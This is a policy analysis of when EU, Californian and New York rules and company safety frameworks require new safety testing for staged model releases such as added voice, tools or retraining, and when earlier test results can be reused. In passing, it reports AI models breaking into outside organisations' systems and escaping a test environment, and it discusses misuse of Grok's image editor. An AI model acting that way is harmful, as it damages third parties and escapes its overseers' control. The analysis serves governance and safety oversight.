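Before a model goes on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and describes each version of the model on offer. It includes the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's reasoning would no longer hold.

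That last item could be very useful in a staged release. OpenAI argued that GPT-Live posed little cyber risk of its own because it couldn't run code. In a Model Report, OpenAI would be expected to list "GPT-Live gains the ability to run code" among the conditions that would undo the argument. Anyone checking a later release could then compare it with the list instead of deciding afresh whether the change was important.

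Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. They also include a material change in how people use the model or in the systems it is part of, and a serious incident involving the same model or a similar one. The signatory must carry out a full assessment as part of the update.

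Adding a browser or a place to run code is therefore close to one of the named examples. Whether adding voice qualifies is less clear, because none of the examples involves a change in modality. It could still qualify if it gives the model new abilities or changes how people use it, for example if they begin talking to it for hours a day.

The word "material" gives a developer some discretion. On a strict reading, any material change in affordances is itself grounds for a new assessment, since Measure 7.6 lists it as an example. On a looser reading, the company must update the report only if the change also weakens its safety case, so adding a tool that makes the model much more useful but no more dangerous would not require an update. The strict reading fits the list better. It is also safer, because a company that hasn't assessed a material change can't easily know whether its safety case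 still holds.

When OpenAI released GPT-Live to developers in September 2026, its own promise to reassess its cyber safeguards covered only additional tools. Under the code, it would also have to ask whether the voice model's integration into other systems had changed materially. It appears to have done so, since developers could now choose the model behind the voice. The code doesn't require a company to mention such an assessment when it announces a release.

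Widening access can also matter, even if the model itself doesn't change. The code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first and expanding access as monitoring results come in. If a company's safety case relied on that limit, opening the model to everyone removes a safeguard, so the company should update the case first.

### Deadlines for the assessment and the report

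When a company deliberately changes a model and offers the changed version on the market, Measure 7.6 requires it to finish the full assessment and the updated report before release. If the update is needed for another reason, such as an outside discovery that makes the old tests look unreliable, the company only has to finish them within a reasonable time.

For its most capable models, a signatory also gives the AI Office a new report at least every six months, based on another full assessment. This covers a developer that adds ten small features, none of which seems material by itself. The company can skip a report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. A cheaper model, such as the smaller version of GPT-Live, may fall outside the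 six-month rule because it isn't among the company's most capable.

Measure 7.7 requires a company to give the AI Office its first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and any update within five business days of confirming it. The company may deliver either one up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for accepting the risk and describe any important changes to the wider risk landscape.

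Suppose a company plans to add code execution to a model on Monday 11 January 2027 and confirms its updated report on the Friday before. The AI Office would normally receive the report by 15 January. If the 15 days are added to the usual five, as the text seems to allow, the report might not arrive until 5 February. Users would have had the new tool for more than three weeks before the AI Office saw the full results. The company would still have had to complete the tests before 11 January, because the allowance delays only the submission of the report.

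Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary, so outsiders may learn less than the AI Office. A customer or journalist generally can't check whether a company did a full assessment before adding a feature.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can now evaluate models even before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and order a company to correct a problem.

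Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

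The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. It did so after models from both companies had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed the requests in October.

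Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. This matters for staged releases because a developer has to test a new tool before offering it to customers, and these incidents show that the testing itself can harm outsiders. Signatories to the code are expected to manage risk during development as well as after release, which supports reading the Act to cover such escapes, although the code can't extend the Act's scope.

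By early December the only known enforcement was such requests, and no company had publicly received a fine under these rules, so it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will interpret "material". Enforcement may also depend heavily on staffing. When the code came out, the experts who led work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people so that it could make proper use of what companies send.

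### California: a report, on the developer's definition

California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't prescribe any test. The report must give the release date, supported languages, output modalities, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If a model started to produce speech, the list of output modalities would gain an entry. The report doesn't have to cover inputs or tools, so it wouldn't have to mention that a model had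 started to accept photographs.

A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risks are limited to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a model's help with weapons, its unsupervised cyberattacks or other serious crimes, or its escape from control. A voice that makes lonely users dependent on it would fall outside this definition, however many people it affected.

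The law requires testing indirectly, by holding large developers to their own rules. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk and reviews those assessments before deployment. A developer that commits in its framework to a biological-weapons evaluation before every major release breaks the law if it skips one. The law doesn't require testing for a new voice unless the developer's framework does.

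SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. One company could count any new output modality as substantial, while another could count only a large rise in measured capability. The two could then release identical features, one with a report and one without, and both comply with the law. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they needn't explain how they decide.

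There are reasonable arguments for letting developers write their own definitions. Legislators can't foresee every kind of feature, and a fixed definition might require reports on trivial changes while missing important ones. A published definition also gives the state's Attorney General a clear standard to enforce, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, developers benefit from writing loose definitions, which commit them to less and are therefore harder to violate.

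It is also unclear whether adding a tool to a model requires a new report. SB 53 regulates the model, and a developer can add a browser without changing the weights. The developer could argue that it has modified only the product around the model and so needs no new report, however powerful the tool. A developer can avoid this dispute by naming tools in its framework beforehand.

GPT-Live's delegation to a second model, GPT-5.5, poses a similar problem. SB 53 wouldn't cover GPT-Live directly if training it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total, including those used for any model it was built from. GPT-5.5 could be covered, but letting a new voice model delegate to it doesn't obviously modify it.

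### What counts as deployment

The law's definition of "deploy" also affects when the first report is due. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can give a new voice mode to red teamers for months without publishing anything. This is sensible, since the developer wouldn't yet have results to report.

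Limited trials are harder to classify. A hundred paid testers looking for flaws are clearly evaluating a model, but a thousand subscribers who get a feature early and use it for their own purposes look much more like ordinary users, even if the company calls the trial a test and studies their feedback. The classification depends on the primary purpose of the access, so the label "alpha" or "preview" shouldn't decide it, though a developer might rely on the label until someone objects.

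Using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment under California's SB 53, because employees aren't a third party. The law separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 does not require a new report when a developer gives more people access to a deployed model without changing it, even if the number of users grows from a thousand to a hundred million. It also does not require one when a developer publishes the weights of a model that customers could already use through an API.

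### Where New York differs

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely and uses the same term, "substantially modified", so a new voice or tool raises the same questions as in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban in later amendments.

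New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, and large developers must file statements with it about themselves and their owners. The office can write regulations, so it could eventually narrow what developers may leave out of their definitions. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

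### Grok and the Digital Services Act

A platform can have a duty to assess a new AI feature even if no rule for model developers applies. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. This comes closer than anything in the AI Act to a binding rule that a company must assess a feature before launch, though it leaves the choice of tests to the platform.

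The Commission is applying that rule to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok alter it by typing a short request. People used this to create images that undressed women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate calculated from a sample.

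The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If proven, the suspected failures would infringe Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act, PPC Land reports.

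X had by then published risk assessments for other parts of its service. Vergnolle studied its three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. The argument is persuasive, at least for a version of Grok that users can prompt in a public reply and that posts its pictures on X.

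The timing of the feature shows why annual assessments aren't enough. A platform can add an image editor a month after finishing its yearly report and expose millions of people to it long before the next report is due. The duty to assess critical functions before launch is meant to close that gap, but it works only if the platform admits that a function is critical. The Commission can overrule the platform's judgement, as it may do with X, though so far it has stepped in only after harm had occurred.

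The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it, and the Commission had announced no preliminary findings. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out preliminary findings about scam advertisements in proceedings that had begun in April 2024. Meta can now reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If the Grok case took as long to reach preliminary findings, they would arrive in the autumn of 2028. By then, X might have replaced the feature several times.

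The code for model developers would have suited this case less well, even though xAI signed its safety chapter. Sexualised images of real people aren't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so xAI would have had to identify them as a systemic risk itself. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Whether that ban covers an image editor like Grok's depends on the editor's safeguards.

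### Which changes trigger which duties

The table covers a model that is already on the market and falls under the AI Act and the state laws. On very large platforms, the Digital Services Act also applies. It requires a risk assessment before the launch of any of these changes that amounts to a new function likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks.

| Change | AI Act (binding) | EU Code (signatories only) | California, and New York from 2027 |
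|---|---|---|---|
| Image input added | Update technical documentation; keep assessing systemic risk | Full assessment before release if the change is material | New report only if the developer's definition covers it |
| Voice output added | As for image input; also mark the audio as AI-generated | Full assessment before release if material; test in speech where relevant to the risk | As for image input; any new report must list audio |
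| Browser or code execution added | Keep assessing systemic risk | Full assessment before release if material; tools are a named example | Unclear if the weights stay the same; depends on the developer's definition |
| Weights trained further | Update technical documentation; keep assessing systemic risk | Full assessment before release if material; further training is a named example | New report if "substantially modified" |
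| More users, same configuration | Keep assessing systemic risk | Light test if access is a trigger point; full assessment if the safety case relied on limited access | None |
| Weights published unchanged | Update technical documentation; keep assessing systemic risk | Full assessment before release if the safety case relied on keeping them private | None if already deployed |
| Six months since the last report | No fixed date | Full assessment and new report for the most capable models, with exceptions | None |

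## How companies decide that a change is large enough to test again

California lets each large developer define "substantially modified", and the EU code lets signatories judge whether a change is "material". Whether a new voice or tool leads to new tests therefore depends heavily on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets the Californian and European rules. Anthropic made a similar split shortly before SB 53 took effect. It explained at the time that it was keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy and had written a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. Google DeepMind has a single framework.

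These documents describe five kinds of trigger for new tests. The table applies each to three changes: adding voice to a model without changing its weights, giving the same model a place to run code, and retraining the model slightly, for instance to follow instructions better.

| Trigger | Voice added | Code tool added | Small retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise in training compute | No | No | No |
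| Time since the last assessment | Yes, but perhaps months late | Yes, but perhaps months late | Yes, but perhaps months late |
| Large rise in measured capability | Unlikely | Only if someone tests the model with the tool | Only if scores rise |
| Significant change in deployment | Only if the company thinks voice affects a risk it tracks | Likely, unless earlier tests included such a tool | No |
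| Judgement of a committee or official | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

### Compute and the calendar

Anthropic's former triggers are the easiest to check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard if its "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had risen fourfold. Doubling the computing power and using a method twice as efficient would be enough. A model also met the standard if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise, it needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordered an assessment.

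An auditor could check most of this with a training log and a calendar. But a compute trigger is nearly useless for staged releases, because adding a new voice or tool may require no training, and a small retraining increases compute by far less than fourfold.

Testing at fixed intervals eventually catches changes that nobody thought important. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at three months, and the company once finished its tests three days late. It then moved to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often instead of well, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This is a fair reason, since rushed tests tend to do a poor job of drawing out what a model can do. But the longer interval means that such a change can go unexamined for twice as long.

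Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold trigger. Under the version that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it offers to the public. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added a tool the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover it.

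Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the Model Reports that the EU code requires for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". The code's exception is narrower because it also requires that the model's propensities and affordances haven't changed. A model that gains a coding tool has new affordances even if its weights are identical. An employee who followed only OpenAI's document might therefore skip an update that the code requires.

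### Measured capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most developed trigger of this kind. The company conducts what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It assesses a later version again if that version is a "substantial modification", meaning that it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

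To decide whether a new version needs testing again, the company compares versions after post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. It considers the new version's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability evaluations. This is a sensible way to handle a small retraining, because the company can use the lighter evaluations to decide whether to run the full ones.

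OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI can't know that an increase is unexpected until it has measured it. The Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this problem with lighter tests that OpenAI "may from time to time" run, for example when it releases an updated model.

Google DeepMind's method works less well when a model's weights stay the same, because a training run triggers the comparison. Connecting an existing model to a code tool involves no training run, so it would not trigger a comparison. Modality is one of the listed factors to consider, but the list is used only after a comparison has begun. Adding voice often involves training, as it did for GPT-4o, so it is more likely than adding a tool to trigger a comparison.

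The companies address part of this problem well by testing the model with tools before customers get them. Google DeepMind tries to give a model suitable scaffolding and computing power during its evaluations, so that the results also cover products people will probably build with it. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with the best scaffolding available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model has already used a code tool to attack practice networks and failed, the company learns little new about its hacking ability when it gives customers the same tool six weeks later.

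But testers can only include the tools they foresee. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. These capability tests also do not test the safeguards.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't define how large a difference is significant, and it doesn't mention modalities or tools. A small, cheap model could improve a great deal without triggering an analysis, as long as it remained less capable than Anthropic's best model. That makes sense for raw ability, because someone intending misuse could already get it from the better model, but it makes less sense if the cheaper model has weaker safeguards.

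Capability triggers have also become harder to apply as models have improved. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that struggles to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold will also struggle to tell whether an update has caused it to cross.

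Meta and xAI add two variations, both described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that the company has described in advance. A model could stop meeting that definition without changing at all, if a competitor's release made the same dangerous ability available elsewhere.

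xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmark thresholds, which are easier for outsiders to check than a word like "significantly". But xAI isn't among the nine companies that METR lists as specifying when or how often they evaluate their models. A precise threshold does little for a staged release if nothing obliges the company to measure again.

### New features and new uses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to describing a staged release. The deployments it covers include a significant change in the conditions under which OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features". The change must make the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". There must also be a plausible chance that the deployment reaches a danger threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't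 address.

The last condition excludes many changes, because OpenAI has thresholds for only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A voice is surely a significant feature, but it seems unlikely to push a model over any of those thresholds. The severe risk it most plausibly increases is manipulation, which the Frontier Governance Framework includes without defining any levels. OpenAI also believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. A new voice can therefore satisfy both frameworks without anyone measuring how persuasive it is.

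The code tool is more likely to trigger new tests, because it can invalidate the argument that a model lacks the access it would need to do harm. OpenAI accepts this argument and made it for GPT-Live. If the safety case rested instead on low hacking scores obtained with a similar tool, the case may still hold.

OpenAI's framework mostly doesn't cover small retrainings. If a model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for fine-tuned, compressed or distilled versions of it, unless the company has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. (A distilled version is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.) This rule is reasonable for capability, but retraining can also weaken a model's refusals without changing its benchmark scores, and none of the capability triggers would detect that.

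In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI narrowed the EU code's wording on new features. The code lists additional tools and more computing power per answer, while OpenAI's examples are further post-training, a serious incident, and uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that "materially increase risk". An integration could well be a tool, but none of the examples mentions more computing power. OpenAI also has to judge that a new use raises the risk before that use can prompt a risk assessment. It would be safer to base the decision on the change itself, which engineers can see, and use the assessment to determine how much the risk has risen.

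OpenAI presents the same document as its framework under SB 53. But the phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in it, and OpenAI limits its rule on updating reports to models covered by the EU's AI Act. The closest OpenAI comes to defining the phrase for California is its list of occasions for lighter tests, which includes any release of an updated model. California's Attorney General would have to argue that this isn't enough.

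Anthropic keeps statutory definitions out of its voluntary policy, so its Californian definition is in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have to consult two documents, written for different purposes, to find out whether a new feature needs fresh tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, calls this separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep one framework.

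In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested a broader trigger, under which developers would publish a system card for each release of a covered model and also when they add a major new capability. Adding a code tool could reasonably count as one, even if the model's weights don't change. None of the triggers in Anthropic's own policy mentions added features.

### Who makes the decision

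Each of these triggers contains a word like "significant" or "material", so it matters who interprets it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it's unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. For covered models, the group recommends what to do about safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees the process.

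At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, together with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. The report needs their approval only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind is much vaguer about who decides, referring to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI researcher who reviewed the framework criticizes it for not specifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. This vagueness matters most for the two-part test of substantial modification, because the second part depends on what Google DeepMind believes about its own earlier reasoning.

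Outsiders mostly learn about decisions to test, not decisions to skip testing. OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing and its reasons for release, but only for "major deployments". Anthropic publishes its risk analyses with some redactions. Neither company promises to announce when it decides a new feature doesn't need fresh tests, the decision outsiders would most want to check. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, which might catch a missed trigger, but the reviewers don't judge whether its conclusions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises Risk Reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

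One argument for leaving these decisions to the company is that its staff know what changed and can act within days. Another is that a public ruling on every minor update would make the important ones harder to notice. But the company also gains from launching early, and two releases in the spring of 2025 showed how much can depend on the label it chooses.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. The current Preparedness Framework, published the next day, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Its list of covered deployments gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term.

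Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards are the industry's main way of disclosing safety testing, though companies publish them voluntarily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that supports transparency laws, argued that GPT-4.1's improvements made a safety report more important, because more capable models can pose greater risks.

When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the decision by arguing that the model brought no new modality or way of interacting with it and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which had a system card. He added that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests. That month, OpenAI published results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page for safety evaluations.

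Heidecke's argument is fairly strong for severe risks, because a model less capable than o3 is unlikely to be the first to help someone build a weapon. The argument is weaker for the model's behaviour. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran about 1,000 simulated cases in April and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. This finding shows why a model that is "not frontier" can still need a published safety assessment, especially when developers are about to replace an older model with it, though it doesn't contradict OpenAI's results because the two companies used different tests.

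OpenAI now has less discretion over which models count as "frontier", because its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU. For those models, OpenAI commits to publishing details of its assessments at launch, in system cards "or in other reporting". Even GPT-Live-1.1 has a system card, so OpenAI no longer seems to reserve them for its most capable systems. OpenAI still relies on its own labels for models below the legal thresholds.

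### "Experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all users of its Gemini app within days. It published the model card, its version of a system card, three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said that it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It also said that it had already tested the model for safety.

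Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, saw the late and thin documentation as part of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In August, the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The company and 15 others had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

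The critics have the better argument about timing. A company can reasonably run a trial with a few hundred people before completing the paperwork, because it is still finding out what it has built. Once everyone with the app can use the model, the risks are those of a full release, even if the company considers the product unfinished and calls it "experimental".

Google DeepMind's current framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, even if the company calls the release experimental. The company can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro's release to all app users would clearly have been too broad to fit that example.

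That rule governs when Google DeepMind tests, but the 2025 dispute was mostly about when it published its safety report. SB 53 now covers publication as well. A developer breaks the law if it opens a new model above California's computing threshold to the public and posts its first safety report three weeks later, whatever it calls the release.

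## Deciding which earlier results can be reused

A company that tests a new stage rarely repeats every earlier test. It runs some new tests and relies on earlier results for the rest, as OpenAI did for both of its voice releases. This saves weeks of work and lets testers concentrate on what has changed. But an earlier result is reliable only to the extent that the company can show it still applies to the new configuration.

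### Four premises

Suppose a developer tested a text model for help with biological weapons, found the risk acceptable, and now wants to add voice without repeating the test. Its argument needs four premises:

- Voice opens no new route to the harm.
- The new configuration is no more capable at the relevant tasks than the one the developer tested.
- The safeguards still cover the new configuration.
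- Nobody has developed a better test in the meantime.

If one of these is false, the old conclusion may still be right, but the developer no longer has grounds for relying on it.

Checking the premise about new routes depends heavily on imagination. Before testing, staff list the ways someone could use the model to cause harm and choose tests to match. Adding voice changes little for a chemist who wants a recipe, but it lets a scammer have the model talk to a pensioner in the voice of a bank clerk. A score on written questions about fraud doesn't measure that. If nobody thinks of the scenario, the old results won't reveal the gap, so it is worth giving testers at least a few days to explore the new feature without a script.

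The premise about capability works in only one direction. If a model with a code tool fails to break into practice networks, the same model without the tool will almost certainly fail too. But a failure without the tool is weak evidence of what the model could do with it. The premise can also fail when the developer allows more computing power per answer, or when retraining improves one dangerous skill without changing the model's general benchmark scores.

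Test results for safeguards are harder to reuse than those for ability, because safeguards can depend on details of the product that seem unrelated to safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, without scaffolding and with three kinds of it, and scored 60,112 answers. On average, two of the scaffolds lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, within a two-point margin Gringras had set beforehand. The third splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

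Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer that relied on the average result for its own model could have been badly wrong in either direction. Gringras concludes that safety needs to be tested in each configuration.

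Part of the drop came from the test itself. Many questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold tended to lose the answer options when it split a question up. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable options before the split, but afterwards at most five still had them at any one position among the copies. The copies were therefore answering a different kind of question, and a change of format alone can move safety scores by 5 to 20 points. Scores from two stages are comparable only if the test measures the same thing at both.

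Lost details can weaken a safeguard as well, as in the handover from GPT-Live to GPT-5.5.

The last premise can fail even if the model hasn't changed, because testers learn better ways of drawing out its abilities or someone writes a harder and more realistic set of tasks. A result from January may therefore be out of date by June. The EU code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

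### Writing the argument down

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that link the two. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to systems that keep changing in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. When a developer adds a feature, its staff can check which claims the feature affects.

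Some safety claims predictably become false as capabilities are released. Lee and colleagues give the examples of a system that "processes text only" and one that can run only approved tools. They call these control-based claims, because safety depends on limits that the developer imposes from outside. The text-only claim becomes false when voice launches, and every conclusion that depended on it needs a new basis. But a claim that the model is incapable of serious harm however people use it could still hold after the developer adds a new tool, provided the original tests gave the model tools of that kind.

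One recommendation for systems that change continually is a "living" safety case. Each update goes through a formal change procedure that includes a way to roll it back, staff compare the new version with the old one, and safety indicators must stay within bounds set in advance. Each piece of evidence is dated and linked to the version it came from. These practices are sensible for a staged release, where people can easily forget which capabilities were switched on when testers obtained a result.

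Two of the paper's examples would be risky to copy, though. In one, staff infer that a medical tool is safe because it resembles an older tool and "only the interface has changed". In a staged release, the changed interface may be what creates the risk. Lee and colleagues do warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. The other example is the comparison they suggest after an update, which requires "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. That standard is too weak, for the statistical reasons given below, and they use a better one elsewhere in the paper.

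### The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test

The most detailed official rules on relying on an earlier model are in Appendix 2 of the European Commission's code of practice. They let a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The signatory compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a voice model might qualify for biological weapons but not for manipulation. Each comparison is between single model versions, and versions with different tools or safeguards count as different. A developer can therefore compare the same weights before and after adding a browser.

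A reference model must normally have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The signatory must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the code assumes this knowledge for the signatory's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable.

A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 is exempt from the first of these requirements. GPT-4o, for example, could be a reference even if it never had the code's full assessment. This was a practical way to start the system, but it means a new model can gain its status by resembling one that nobody assessed to the same standard.

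The new model then has to meet three conditions, which correspond roughly to the first three premises above:

| Premise | Condition in Appendix 2 | How it could fail at a new stage |
|---|---|---|
| No new route to harm | The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario | Voice makes live telephone fraud possible |
| No greater capability | Scores on light benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, are no higher, within a negligible margin of error | The benchmarks leave out the new tool |
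| Safeguards still cover it | No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially | Nobody has tried to break the voice filter, so nobody knows of a difference |

A model can still qualify after minor gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. Requiring this margin is a good rule because it makes uncertainty count against the developer, which might otherwise benefit from running a small, noisy test.

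The condition on safeguards is the weakest of the three because it refers to known differences, and a developer that has done little testing of a new channel will know of few. The word "foreseeably" helps somewhat, since anyone can foresee that a filter built for typed text might miss speech. An AI Office official reading the report could reasonably ask what the signatory did to look for differences.

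If a model has this status for a given risk, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly report.

The signatory must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers that want to follow the code, would also allow lighter evaluations that only confirm the model is within established bounds. It would still require full assessments for every risk where the models aren't similar, and continued monitoring for surprises.

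A developer can also reuse a single result without claiming this status, because the code separately excuses signatories from repeating assessments that are still appropriate. The status matters mainly because it removes outside testing. This is awkward, since an outsider could usefully check whether the two models are similar.

If a model no longer qualifies as a reference, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were worse than previously thought, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped. In a staged release, a company that used its text model as the reference for voice, then image input, then a browser could have three sets of skipped assessments to complete in the same six months.

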